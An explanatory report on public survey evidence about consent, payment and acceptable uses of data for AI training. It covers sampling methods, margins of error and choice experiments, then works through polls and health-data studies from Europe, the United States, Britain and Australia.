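# What the public thinks about consent, payment and acceptable use in AI: the survey evidence and its bearing on alignment

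## What do these surveys ask, and how do they measure it?

AI developers train their models on things people have made, such as web pages, photographs, recordings, chat messages and medical scans. A model is a program that learns patterns from these examples, called its training data, and uses them to write text, produce images or make predictions. Developers rarely asked the people behind this material for permission first. Polling firms, universities, governments and campaign groups have since asked the public what they think about this. Some questions are about permission and payment. Others are about model use, meaning what a finished system does, including any decisions about people that it makes or informs.

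A percentage from one of these surveys means little unless the reader knows which question people answered and how they were selected to answer it. The questions are easier to understand with some knowledge of how data gets into a model.

### How data reaches a model

The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the usual stages of developing an AI model. A developer gathers data, often billions of items, then removes duplicates and filters out harmful or low-quality material. Software breaks the text into tokens, short chunks that the model handles as numbers. In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts missing or upcoming words, and the training program adjusts it according to its errors. In fine-tuning, people write sample answers and rank the model's outputs, and the developer uses the rankings to train a second model to score answers. After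 release, other firms may fine-tune the model again on specialist data, such as a medical dataset for a diagnostic tool.

AI training data come from several sources, and who could give or refuse consent depends on the source. EU law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data by type of source, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists public web datasets, pages that OpenAI's software collected, material from partners, users' conversations, synthetic data from other models, and examples that professionals created for training. The text alone came to more than 10 trillion tokens.

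Website operators usually give or refuse permission to copy public pages through robots.txt, a small file that lists where crawlers (programs that visit and copy pages) may and may not go. OpenAI says its crawler follows the file. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), a study of image-and-text datasets scraped from the web, concludes that robots.txt is not enough to convey owners' consent, because the people who maintain websites often do not own what is on them. A photographer whose picture appears on forty sites would need all forty operators to object.

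For licensed archives, a developer negotiates terms with a publisher, picture agency or data broker. Whether the individual writer or photographer has any say depends on a contract they may have signed years earlier. For users' own chats, the developer deals with the user directly and can ask for consent on screen. That consent is still partial, because a user who discusses a sister's illness also shares data about the sister, who hasn't been asked.

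The fourth route is institutional records, which a hospital, school, employer or government office collected for some other purpose. The institution could ask for permission when it opens the file, when it first shares records with a developer, or again for every new project. It could ask each person or let a committee decide on everyone's behalf. Surveys about health data often focus on these choices.

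Timing matters on every route. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) points out that an objection has no effect on a model already trained on the work. It also notes that an owner deciding at the training stage must either accept every future use of the model or forgo the useful ones too. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, states in its training notice that it may reuse the same material for newer versions, so one permission can cover models that did not exist when the person gave it.

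People also cannot refuse or ask for money unless they know that a developer has their work, and mostly they cannot find out. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a review by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, found that no developer had named the specific websites it crawls, although the EU requests them in its template.

### Opt-in, opt-out and default

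An opt-in rule lets a developer use a person's data only if that person has agreed first, while an opt-out rule lets the developer use it unless the person objects. People can agree or refuse under either rule, so the rules differ only in the default, which is what happens when someone makes no choice.

The choice between opt-in and opt-out can greatly change how many users' chats a developer trains on, even when the users' opinions stay the same. Suppose only 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 users ever open the settings page, and half of those 100 are happy to share their chats. The developer trains on the chats of 50 people under opt-in and 950 under opt-out. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King and colleagues examined the privacy policies of six American developers and found that all six appear to train on users' chats by default. Only some of them offer an opt-out, according to Stanford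 University (2025).

The same policy can be called opt-in or opt-out. Anthropic's notice refers to chats that a user has "opted into" sharing, while Stanford University described the company's 2025 policy as training by default unless the customer opts out. If the switch is already on when the user first sees it, a person who clicks "accept" without reading can be said either to have opted in or to have failed to opt out. When a survey question uses either term without describing the screen, respondents have to imagine the screen for themselves.

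Hosting companies, rather than data owners or developers, sometimes set the default. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) examined how websites signal that they refuse AI training and traced some of the refusals to the companies that host the sites. The shop platforms Shoptet and IdoSell write an opt-out into robots.txt unless the site's owner changes it. Cloudflare and Squarespace offer one that the owner has to switch on. A count of opt-outs on the web therefore partly reflects hosting companies' decisions and is a poor guide to what website owners want.

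### Four questions that polls blur

A survey can ask people whether their own data may be used, or what the rule should be for everyone. People can answer these questions differently without contradicting themselves. Someone who would gladly share her own chats may still think companies should have to ask, and someone who would refuse may accept that a cancer registry cannot contact every patient for permission. The second question is the relevant one for legislation because it measures political opinion, whereas the first at best predicts behaviour.

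"Who should be paid?" is also a separate question. A December 2025 working paper from the Indian government, summarised in the UK government's report, proposed a compulsory licence that would let developers train on any copyright work they can lawfully access, without permission, but require them to pay for it. People can also give permission without expecting payment, as when a patient agrees to donate scans. When a poll asks whether companies should "get permission from and pay" creators, the answers don't distinguish people who want both from those who care about only one.

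The last question is what the model may be used for. Modhvadia's *How do people feel about AI?* presents a survey on this question for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies. The survey covers eight uses, including detecting cancer risk, assessing loan applicants and face recognition by police. A respondent may welcome the cancer tool and still object to how a developer obtained the scans used to train it, so approval of a use is not evidence of consent to the training.

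Answers about rules and uses could matter to developers as well as lawmakers. During fine-tuning, a developer steers the model towards some answers and away from others, using ratings from people and, at Anthropic, a set of written principles. The preferences, values or rules that a developer trains a model to follow are its alignment target. At present the company largely chooses that target, through the raters it hires and the principles it writes. A model that serves the public at large arguably ought to reflect a wider range of opinions, and a survey is one way to find them. Whether a survey answer is good enough for that purpose depends a great deal on how the researchers obtained it.

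### Who answers

Researchers draw a probability sample at random from a list covering the population, usually of home addresses or telephone numbers, so they know each person's chance of selection. The British survey on eight uses of AI, for example, used a sample of 3,513 people from a panel that the research institute NatCen maintains, with extra recruitment among groups that a national sample would otherwise include in small numbers. They included 198 Black respondents and 962 people with few digital skills. Even a random sample is imperfect, because researchers know the chance of selecting an address but, as Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) notes, not the chance that the person living there will agree to take part.

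Most commercial polls instead use a volunteer online panel, whose members signed up to take surveys, often for small rewards. (Pollsters call these "opt-in" panels, a term unrelated to opt-in rules for data.) The polling company picks or weights members so that the sample matches the population in age, sex, region and a few other traits. The sample can still differ from the population in other ways. If volunteers are more relaxed about sharing data than other people of the same age and education, for example, adjusting for age and education won't remove that difference.

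Pew Research Center tested the accuracy of three probability panels and three volunteer samples in the United States by comparing their results with official statistics on 28 subjects, such as smoking, employment and receipt of benefits. The average error was 2.6 percentage points for the probability panels and 5.8 for the volunteer samples, which overstated the share of adults on food stamps by 16 points. But all three probability panels overstated turnout at the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, presumably because people who vote are also more likely to answer surveys. Nobody can run the same test on opinions about AI training, because there are no official statistics on them.

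The test is also three years old, and the threat has changed since. Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, cites work that found signs of AI bots among 6 to 19.6% of respondents on several online panels, and 41% on one. Langer, who runs a rival polling firm, also discusses YouGov's admission that a 2024 study of churchgoing in Britain included enough fraudulent respondents to shift the main result by a few points. Dutwin (2025), who directs a probability panel at the research organisation NORC, is less critical and says that volunteer panels often come close to official figures for a whole country but become less stable for subgroups such as adults under 30. By that rule, which seems fair, a volunteer panel can be used to tell a large majority from a small minority, but it is weak evidence for a six-point difference between young and old people.

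A convenience sample consists of whoever was easy to reach, such as students, visitors to a website or workers on a platform for paid online tasks. Convenience samples overlap with volunteer panels, and some researchers use one term for both. If researchers haven't matched the sample to the population, its percentages describe only the people in it. The sample can still work well for an experiment, which compares groups within it.

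In a public consultation, a government publishes proposals and anyone who cares enough replies, so the results can't be read like those of a survey. The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) reports that its 2024–25 consultation on copyright and AI drew about 11,500 responses, over 3,000 of which followed templates circulated by interested organisations. Of those who used the online form, 88% wanted developers to need a licence in every case, and 3% backed the government's own preference, a copyright exception with an opt-out. The government attributes this split partly to the large response from creators, and the 88% can't be used to estimate the share of British adults who hold that view. The consultation did show who objected and why. Many in the creative industries, for example, thought an opt-out would be impractical. The government has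 since dropped the proposal as its preferred option.

### The margin of error

Pollsters usually report a margin of error of "plus or minus 3 points", which measures how far a result may differ from the true value only because they questioned a sample and not everybody. For a share p in a random sample of n people, the usual formula is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where 1.96 makes the range wide enough to include the true value in 95 samples out of 100.

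Take the 1,053 adults in France whom YouGov questioned online in November 2026, a sample size that comes from Palstra (2026), in *YouGov poll shows overwhelming majority of Europeans do not want Big Tech*, published by the campaign group that commissioned the poll. At 50%, where the margin is widest, the sum is:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,053) = 1.96 × 0.0154 ≈ 0.030

That is 3 points either way, so a result of 50% could mean anything from 47% to 53%. At 80% the margin shrinks to 2.4 points. For a comparison between two countries with samples of this size, the margin is a little over 4 points, because both figures can be off. A subgroup of 200 people has a margin of about 7 points, however large the full sample.

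All of this assumes random selection. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from AAPOR, the American pollsters' professional association, states that the margin does not apply to volunteer online polls. Gallup explains that nobody knows the members' chances of selection. The formula would therefore give 3 points for the French sample if YouGov had drawn those people at random, but the real uncertainty is probably larger by an unknown amount. Weighting widens the margin even for a random sample.

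The formula also leaves out every error that a bigger sample cannot fix. One is coverage error, because an online survey about AI misses people who are not online, and their views on AI may well be unusual. Another comes from question wording. If the phrase "Big Tech" in a question moves answers by ten points, a survey of 100,000 people will give the same slanted result with a tiny margin of error. According to AAPOR's guide, no one can measure the total error of a poll.

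### Experiments inside surveys

Researchers can study the effect of wording and circumstances by varying them at random. In a vignette experiment, randomly chosen groups read different versions of a short story and then judge it. One group might read that a hospital asked each patient before giving scans to a developer, while the other reads that the hospital put up a notice and let patients object. Because the groups are random and the stories are otherwise identical, a clear gap between the groups' judgments must come from the change in the story. With 500 people in each group, the gap must exceed about 6 percentage points to rule out chance at the usual confidence level.

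A vignette experiment works well for testing one or two changes. To test more, researchers can use a conjoint experiment, in which people choose repeatedly between options whose features all vary at random. In *From Prompts to Preferences*, Brauner (2026) calls each feature an "attribute" and its possible values "levels". Health researchers call the choice-based version a discrete choice experiment.

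In an invented example, 300 people each see five pairs of data-sharing schemes and pick one from each pair. The schemes differ in who trains the model, what the person receives and whether there is an opt-out. A computer sets each feature at random, giving one scheme in three an opt-out. In total, there are 1,500 pairs and 3,000 schemes.

| | Schemes shown | Times chosen | Share chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
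| With an opt-out | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |
| Without an opt-out | 2,000 | 900 | 45% |

The average effect of the opt-out is 60 − 45 = 15 percentage points. Because the computer assigned the other features at random, schemes with an opt-out were as likely as those without one to come from a hospital or to offer money, so those features do not bias the comparison. Political scientists call this difference an average marginal component effect.

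The 60% is not the share of people who want an opt-out, and a positive effect does not prove that most people want one. Suppose 40 people in 100 always pick the scheme with an opt-out, while the other 60 mildly dislike having one but decide almost entirely on the money. The opt-out will raise a scheme's chances of being chosen, even though most people would prefer not to have it. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) give the same warning about their own results in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*

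Their study illustrates the method. They recruited 1,919 American job seekers through Prolific, a paid research platform, and asked each to choose eight times between two AI hiring systems. The right to ask for a human assessor from the start, which they call an opt-out, made a system 12.9 percentage points more likely to be chosen. Wrongly rejecting 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% made it 28.5 points more likely. A simple poll would probably have found large majorities for both, without showing that the lower error rate mattered more than twice as much as the opt-out. The opt-out here concerns model use, so the result doesn't show what the same people would want for their data.

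Brauner notes that some respondents in conjoint experiments look at only one or two features, which understates how much the others would matter to an attentive reader. The choices are also hypothetical and have no consequences for the respondent. And the researcher picks the features, so if the table leaves out who profits from the model, the experiment cannot show whether people care about that.

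## Do people want to be asked before AI is trained on their data or work?

Most respondents say yes. In each of six EU countries, between 73% and 87% of adults told YouGov in November 2026 that they oppose technology companies training AI on personal data without asking first. When YouGov asked Americans a broader question in May 2024, 44% opposed training AI on the open internet, 20% accepted it and the rest took neither side. The two polls differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap in opposition to nationality, and the European results are hard to interpret without knowing the law that prompted the poll.

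### Europe's plan to let developers train without asking

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires a company to have a legal ground for using personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. Consent is one ground. Another is "legitimate interest", which lets a company use data without consent if it needs the data for a lawful purpose and the person's interests do not outweigh that purpose. Developers often already rely on legitimate interest to train models, as KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) notes, but the legality of doing so has been in dispute.

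The European Commission wants to settle the dispute in developers' favour. Its Digital Omnibus, a November 2025 package of changes to EU rules on data, privacy and cybersecurity (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), would write into the GDPR that developing and operating AI can count as a legitimate interest. A developer would still have to show that it needs the data and that its interest outweighs the effect on the people concerned. It would also have to use no more data than necessary, be open about the use, and respect an unconditional right to object, according to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*. The proposal is therefore an opt-out rule with conditions. Individual countries could still require consent, an option that the law firm Morrison Foerster calls unhelpful in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*.

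None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, agreed on its version on 21 October 2026. That version keeps both the legitimate interest ground and a right to object (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, though the German objections Rudl describes concern cookies, not AI training. The institutions can negotiate a final text only after the European Parliament settles its own position, which it expects to do in February 2027. In early October, the camps in the Parliament were still far from agreement (Stroebele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*).

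People vs Big Tech, which commissioned the YouGov poll, is campaigning for the Parliament to reject the AI clause. YouGov surveyed adults online in France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Poland and Spain from 11 to 18 November, with national samples ranging from 1,002 in Poland to 1,123 in Germany. According to Palstra's summary, respondents opposed letting technology companies train AI on personal data without asking first, "even if people can opt out later". The announcement includes only the lowest and highest national figures and omits the exact question and the share who answered "don't know", though the group offers full tables on request. The 13% to 27% who did not say they were opposed may be supporters, undecided people or a mixture.

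Sampling problems are unlikely to have created these majorities. Pew Research Center found a 16-point error on food stamps when it tested volunteer panels, and an error that large would still leave 57% opposed in the country with the least opposition. The question's wording is a bigger concern, because a sponsor with a position on the law chose the subject and presumably approved the question.

As summarised, the question is fair in that it mentions the opt-out, which a less scrupulous campaign might have omitted. The word "later" is also fair, because an objection comes too late for a model that has already been trained. Hamburg's data protection authority gave the public that warning in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), when Meta began training on its European users' public posts.

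However, the summary omits the conditions a developer would have to meet. It also refers to "technology companies", although the legal change would cover hospitals and small local firms as well. In the same poll, 52% to 72% of respondents did not trust companies such as Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to protect their personal data when developing AI. Some people who opposed training without permission may have been objecting more to those companies than to the rule, and the published figures don't distinguish between these objections. The campaign also overstates its legal case. Its director, Ava Lee, says the practice has been illegal until now, but its legality was contested.

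Polls like this one can matter in court as well as in parliament, because whether a company has a legitimate interest depends partly on what its users can reasonably expect. The privacy group noyb (2025), which belongs to the same campaign coalition, therefore commissioned the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 Meta users in Germany. Only 7% wanted Meta to use their data for AI training. This is better evidence of what users want than of what they expect, since almost 75% had heard of Meta's plans and people can expect something they don't want. The other 93% don't necessarily object, since some of them may not care.

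### How many people have no opinion

The American poll is older but more fully documented. On 2 and 3 May 2024, YouGov asked 12,876 US adults online whether AI developers "should or should not be allowed" to use the open internet for training, and told them that this "includes large amounts of copyrighted data". YouGov weighted the answers by gender, age, race, education, region and party, and found 44% against and 20% in favour, leaving 36% who chose neither.

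The 36% of Americans who didn't take a side account for much of the gap between the American and European results. Among those who did, 69% were opposed, not far below the lowest European figure. The European percentages still include any undecided respondents in the total, so excluding them too would widen the gap again, but calculating by how much would require the full tables.

The American question also leaves out permission. Someone who thinks developers may train on a novel only if the novelist agrees can't express that view by choosing "should be allowed" or "should not be allowed", and may well be among the 36%. Others probably didn't know enough to answer. In the same survey, 28% thought AI companies rarely or never have permission from copyright holders, 22% thought they usually or always do, and half gave some other answer or none. Party made little difference, with 43% of Democrats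 and 48% of Republicans against training on the open internet.

Talbot Mills Research's *Consolidated findings* (2026), published by SafeAI.org.au, combines several national surveys in Australia with focus groups. In January 2026, the firm asked 2,010 adults how concerned they were about each of 17 possible problems with AI. Of these adults, 72% were concerned about "copyright issues stemming from the training that AI models require", and 82% were concerned about data privacy breaches and surveillance.

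Those results are weaker than they look, because every item on the list concerned at least 66% of respondents, and copyright came near the bottom, level with students cheating on their assessments. People reading a list of bad things tend to call most of them concerning. The order of the items is more informative than the percentages, and it suggests that Australians worry more about what happens to their private information than about authors' rights. In a separate question, 87% called digital privacy important, but that question did not mention AI. None of the published survey questions was about whether developers should need permission, so no Australian figure here can be compared with the European 73% to 87%.

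In the June 2026 focus groups, at least half of the people in each group had heard that developers train AI on creative work without permission or payment. Opinions were somewhat sharper than a month earlier, when moderators explained that developers currently train models overseas and Australian creators receive nothing, and many participants found this too abstract to discuss. Many poll respondents are probably considering the topic for the first time, with about ten seconds to answer.

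Some participants also doubted that being asked is worth much. When the June groups discussed employers who use AI to monitor staff, many argued that a worker who agrees in order to keep a job has not chosen freely. One said, "There's consent, and then there's, you know, consent." This discussion was about the use of models rather than training data, but the same objection applies to anyone who must accept a platform's terms to stay in touch with friends or customers.

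### When respondents choose themselves

The most lopsided figures come from studies with self-selected participants. In a 2025 survey for *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked members of the public and AI practitioners (academics and industry staff who work on AI) whether companies should be able to "train models on publicly available data", such as social media posts, PDFs and YouTube videos, "without explicit informed consent". On a five-point scale, 90% of the 212 members of the public were against and 4% in favour, compared with 64% and 31% of the 76 practitioners.

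Loakman and Lin found these people through university email lists, social media, industry contacts, Reddit and SurveySwap, a website whose users fill in one another's questionnaires. They also encouraged participants to pass the survey on. More than half of the respondents were born between 1981 and 1996, most lived in Europe, and 30% of the "public" worked in technology outside AI. The survey was available only in English.

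Loakman and Lin did not draw their respondents at random, and people who dislike AI training may have been keener to fill in a survey about it. This is a bigger problem than the small samples. With random samples of the same size, the margin of error would be about 4 points for the public's 90% and 11 points for the practitioners' 64%, so both would still be majorities.

Suppose 10,000 people see a survey link, and 7,500 of them oppose training without consent. If 3% of the opponents respond but only 1% of the others do, the survey receives 225 answers from opponents and 25 from everyone else. In that case, 90% of respondents would be opposed, compared with 75% of the people who saw the link. Showing the link to ten times as many people would not correct this if the response rates stayed the same.

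There are signs that something like this happened. Loakman and Lin compare their results with a 2024 Pew Research Center survey of more than 5,000 American adults and over 1,000 AI researchers. In Pew's survey, 17% of the public and 56% of the researchers expected AI to have a good effect in the long run, compared with 10% of the public and 33% of the practitioners in Loakman and Lin's. The surveys were done in different years and on different continents, which may account for some of the gap.

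The gap between practitioners and the public is statistically significant, but recruitment again makes it hard to interpret, since Loakman and Lin used Reddit and SurveySwap specifically to widen the public sample. They suggest the gap arises because practitioners find it burdensome to trace rights holders and stand to gain professionally from faster research. Both explanations are plausible, but the survey did not test them. They also discuss the result as a finding about copyright, but the question does not use that word, so respondents might have been thinking of a novelist's rights or of their own holiday photographs.

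Most of the AI practitioners who responded to the study opposed training without consent. Because they work on AI, it is hard to argue that they misunderstand how such training works, as is sometimes said of its opponents.

Respondents to the UK government's consultation on copyright were even more self-selected. Of the 10,112 people and organisations that used the online form, 88% wanted to require a licence in every case, while 3% supported the government's own plan, a copyright exception with an opt-out. Another 7% wanted to leave the law unchanged, 0.5% chose an exception without an opt-out, and 1.5% expressed no preference.

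The 3% who agreed with the government were about 300 of those who chose to reply, not "just 3% of the public", as TechRadar reported in *The UK government gets it spectacularly wrong on AI*. The article also states that the government's plan received the least support, but the exception without an opt-out received less. According to the UK government's account, most respondents from the creative industries strongly opposed the preferred plan, while most from the technology sector favoured one of the two exceptions. If ten times as many software firms had replied, the 88% would have been lower even if nobody's views had changed.

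A low share of respondents without an opinion is a useful warning sign that a survey may have drawn mainly people who already had a view. The share was 36% when YouGov questioned ordinary members of its American panel, 6% among Loakman and Lin's public respondents and 1.5% in the government consultation. The questions differed, but people with no view on AI and copyright rarely respond to a consultation on the subject.

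A consultation can still reveal views that a poll with fixed options would miss. About 80 officials read the responses by hand and found proposals outside the government's four options, such as an exception limited to research.

### What asking would cost

The three studies that put a question about permission or training directly to respondents gave these results:

| | Who answered | Against | In favour | Neither |
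|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palstra, six EU countries, 2026 | 1,002 to 1,123 adults per country | 73–87% | not given | not given |
| YouGov, United States, 2024 | 12,876 adults | 44% | 20% | 36% |
| Loakman and Lin, public, 2025 | 212 volunteers | 90% | 4% | 6% |
| Loakman and Lin, practitioners, 2025 | 76 volunteers | 64% | 31% | 5% |

Opponents outnumber supporters wherever both figures are available, and in the European poll they are a clear majority. An industry-commissioned poll suggests the opposite, but the studies in the table agree even though the researchers recruited respondents in very different ways. It is reasonable to conclude that training without permission is unpopular in these countries. It is unclear how unpopular it is, or what people would give up to prevent it.

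The American and academic questions mention no disadvantage to requiring consent, and neither does Palstra's summary of the European one. Respondents can therefore say yes without considering whether they would accept a worse chatbot, a higher subscription price or a longer wait for a medical tool.

Asking for permission would place a burden on the people who want to be asked, because every request takes some attention. Europeans know this from years of cookie banners, the website notices that ask visitors for permission to track them. The Digital Omnibus is partly an attempt to reduce the number of these banners. White quotes the Commission's aim to "limit consent fatigue", and Rudl reports that the Council wants to stop websites from repeating the question for four months after a visitor has answered. A person can sincerely want AI developers to ask first and also be sick of clicking on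 such notices, a conflict that a poll will miss if it covers only the first view.

The costs to developers are harder to put into a question, because nobody knows how large they are. Loakman and Lin mention the expense of tracing rights holders and the advantage that stricter rules might give competitors in more permissive countries. The UK government acknowledged in its March 2026 report that it has "limited and uncertain evidence" on how copyright affects AI development, and that it is unsure whether reform would attract much investment. A poll question stating that "requiring permission would make AI tools 10% more expensive" would therefore rely on an invented figure. An experiment could randomly vary a hypothetical price increase to find the point at which support falls.

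Australians' answers about AI regulation in general suggest that even a mild mention of a downside can affect results, as can the options offered. In January 2026, Talbot Mills Research gave respondents three approaches to choose from. Strict rules that limit risk, "even if it slows innovation", attracted 36%, while 53% preferred a balanced approach that protects people and still allows innovation. When the firm offered only two choices, 69% supported strict regulation. Many people who wanted a compromise evidently chose strict regulation when no compromise was offered. The choice between asking first and training without consent also has only two options, so some of the majority against training without consent might accept something in between, such as a prominent notice and an easy way to refuse before training begins.

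Respondents may also doubt that the cost is real. In the May 2026 focus groups, moderators raised the possibility that Australia would lose investment if it kept its copyright rules. A few participants were concerned, but many thought it would make no difference, and some recalled how Google had behaved when Australia discussed payment for news content. Participants showed no particular desire to soften the law. Because many did not expect to lose investment, their answers don't show that they think permission is worth losing it. A survey that asks people to weigh permission against a cost would also have to ask whether they believe in that cost.

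## How much does it matter whose data, who uses it and for what?

Pollsters who asked about permission mostly referred to "personal data" or "the open internet" as a whole, and said little about who would train the model or what it would do. Experiments on health records suggest that these details change many people's answers. In an Australian experiment, replacing a university with a private company lowered predicted willingness to share from 71% to 52%. It is harder to say which detail matters most, because the answer depends heavily on the options the researchers offered.

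### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum distinguishes privacy from secrecy. Under her theory of contextual integrity, each setting, such as a clinic, a bank or a friendship, has norms about what information may pass to whom, and a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks them. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists the five features that define a flow: the type of information, the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, and the terms on which it passes, such as in confidence or with consent. A patient who tells a doctor about a miscarriage breaks no norm. If the receptionist then tells the patient's employer, the information and the person it is about are the same, but the recipient and the terms have changed.

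The theory conflicts with a common defence of AI training, that developers may use anything online because it is public. A blogger expects people to read and perhaps quote her posts, but a developer who copies them into a dataset is a different recipient with different intentions. One interviewee in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) described realising that her openly published research blogs had become training data and that she had no say in it. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which draws on social media complaints about AI, quotes a user who learned of a platform's deal with an AI company after two years of posts had been used for training. These examples show that some people object to the reuse of public material, but not how many do.

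Contextual integrity predicts that the same person will accept some AI training projects and reject others, depending on how the features combine. People might let a hospital train a model on their scans and a bank train one on their payments, but not the other way round. The theory doesn't predict how much each feature matters, so it is compatible with many different results, though evidence that the features made no difference would count against it.

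### Experiments on health records

Varhol, Norman and colleagues (2023), in *Public preference on sharing health data to inform research*, surveyed 1,003 members of an Australian online panel in late 2021. Each person read 12 descriptions of a scheme for linking health records and said whether they would share their data with it. The descriptions varied in who would analyse the data, which other records the scheme would add, whether the research had to benefit the public or the patients themselves, who would manage the data, and what improvement to expect.

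The researchers fitted a logistic regression, a model that converts a score into a probability. The score for the comparison scheme, in which university researchers analyse health records linked to government-subsidised treatment and prescriptions, was 0.878. Handing the analysis to private companies subtracted 0.793. The predicted shares of people willing to take part are therefore:

University: 1 / (1 + e^−0.878) ≈ 71%

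Private companies: 1 / (1 + e^−(0.878 − 0.793)) ≈ 52%

If the companies' scheme also linked health records to outside data such as supermarket loyalty cards, the prediction would fall to 37%. Purpose made almost no difference, but both purposes tested were benign, so the experiment can't show how Australians would react to marketing or profit, although "private companies" may well have made respondents think of both.

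*US Privacy Laws Go Against Public Preferences* (Schmit, Giannouchos and colleagues, 2021) included marketing and profit among the purposes for using data. In February 2020, 504 American adults saw 12 pairs of scenarios and chose the one in each pair they were more comfortable with. Purpose had the largest effect, with scores ranging from +10.1 for promoting population health to −11.7 for profit-driven activity on the study's scale of relative value. Scores for users ranged from +6.4 for university researchers to −4.5 for businesses. The type of record hardly mattered, but much of American privacy law sets different rules for health, education and consumer data.

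Every scenario in that study involved identifiable data used without consent, so it can't show how much consent matters. *Consumer Views on Privacy Protections and Sharing of Personal Digital Health Information* (Gupta, Iyengar and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence on that. In July 2020, 3,539 members of an American probability panel rated, from 1 to 5, their willingness to share data in nine scenarios about diabetes. Asking permission raised the average rating by 0.32 points. Using the data for marketing instead of research lowered it by 0.40, and giving it to a technology company instead of a university hospital lowered it by 0.17. For the same purpose, a technology company that asks permission would therefore be rated slightly higher than a hospital that doesn't, but permission did not fully make up for a marketing purpose.

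The same survey included a second experiment, which tested nine types of data instead of two. Grande, Mitra and colleagues (2022) found in *Consumer Willingness to Share Personal Digital Information for Health-Related Uses* that the type of data now mattered most. Respondents were 0.56 points less willing to share bank and card data than health records, and 0.22 points more willing to share step counts from a phone.

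One way to compare the four experiments is to take the gap between the best-liked and worst-liked version of each feature and divide it by the sum of all the gaps. Gupta and colleagues and Grande and colleagues publish these shares, and the same calculation on the average effects from the other two studies gives the remaining rows:

| Share of total weight | User | Purpose | Type of data | Consent | Other features |
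|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varhol and colleagues, Australia | 51% | 2% | 30% | not varied | 18% |
| Schmit and colleagues, US | 30% | 59% | 11% | not varied | none |
| Gupta and colleagues, US | 13% | 30% | 6% | 24% | 28% |
| Grande and colleagues, US | 17% | 12% | 59% | not varied | 11% |

The share for type of data rose from 6% to 59% within a single survey because the share depends on which types are compared. Gupta and colleagues compared only health records with location data from phone apps, which Grande and colleagues found that people rated almost identically. Any feature will look unimportant if researchers offer two similar versions of it. A claim that "people care more about purpose than about consent" therefore applies only to the particular purposes tested. In all four experiments, however, companies did worse than universities or hospitals.

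None of the four studies included AI training as a purpose, so applying their results to it takes some inference. They also report mostly average effects, which can't show whether people's view of one feature depends on the others. Schmit and colleagues note that marketing, generally unpopular, scored +2.6 when a university did it. But the separate scores for universities (+6.4) and marketing (−4.2) add up to +2.2, so this is weak evidence that people judge marketing differently when a university does it.

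### Why companies do worse

The UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) found the same dislike of companies in late 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT and before most people had used a chatbot. For CDEI's *Public Attitudes to Data and AI Tracker Survey* (2022), 4,257 British adults each chose between six pairs of data-sharing arrangements. They chose arrangements involving the National Health Service (NHS) 69% of the time, compared with 42% for big technology companies and 36% for social media companies. Purpose mattered less, except that people disliked targeted advertising. CDEI suggests that respondents may have inferred the purpose from the organisation, since a "new product" from the NHS sounds like a treatment and one from a social media company sounds like an app.

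Working with a hospital can make patients more comfortable sharing their data with a company. In *The use of personal health information outside the circle of care*, Tosoni, Voruganti and colleagues (2021) questioned 222 patients at a Toronto cancer centre in 2019. Of these, 83% were comfortable sharing health information or samples with the hospital's own researchers, and 27% with for-profit businesses such as drug or insurance companies. The figure was 50% for companies working in partnership with the hospital and 32% for companies that only asked the hospital for the data. This fits Nissenbaum's theory well, because the hospital's continued involvement keeps the data closer to the setting in which patients gave it.

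A coefficient for "private companies" doesn't show whether people object to profit itself or to later uses of their data that they can't foresee. *Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence research* (Kuo, O'Hanlon and colleagues, 2026) reports on eight online focus groups held with 41 people in Britain in 2024. Many suspected that a company would gather data for a good cause and then sell it or use it in its other businesses. One participant said of companies that "illness is money for them". But others thought that companies had the resources to complete the work, and several didn't mind profit as long as patients benefited. For these participants, the main objection was to unforeseeable later uses, which a contract could at least restrict.

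The groups discussed three scenarios and became less comfortable with each. The first was a university cancer study that needed limited data, the second was a general research database, and the third combined a child's records, transfer abroad and a commercial partner. Because the third scenario changed several things at once, it is unclear which change caused the most concern. Participants felt they would lose control of data in a general database, where anyone might later come up with a new use for it. They also worried that children might grow up to disagree with their parents' decision, and that future technology might identify people in records that are anonymous today. One participant with bipolar disorder said the diagnosis had already been used against them. That person had more to fear from a leak than the average respondent, a difference that is hidden when a survey reports only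 an average effect for "health records".

*Opinions of the UK general public and stroke survivors* (Heseltine-Carp, Thurtson and colleagues, 2025) reports almost no opposition to a plan to train stroke-prediction models on the records of 118,736 patients in south-west England. Patients who have opted out would be excluded. All 16 focus group participants and all 14 people interviewed in hospital accepted the plan, as did 60 of the 61 people who answered an online survey. Several gave the purpose as their reason, and some mentioned a relative's stroke. Three people in the groups and interviews said that companies such as insurers or drug firms should not get the data.

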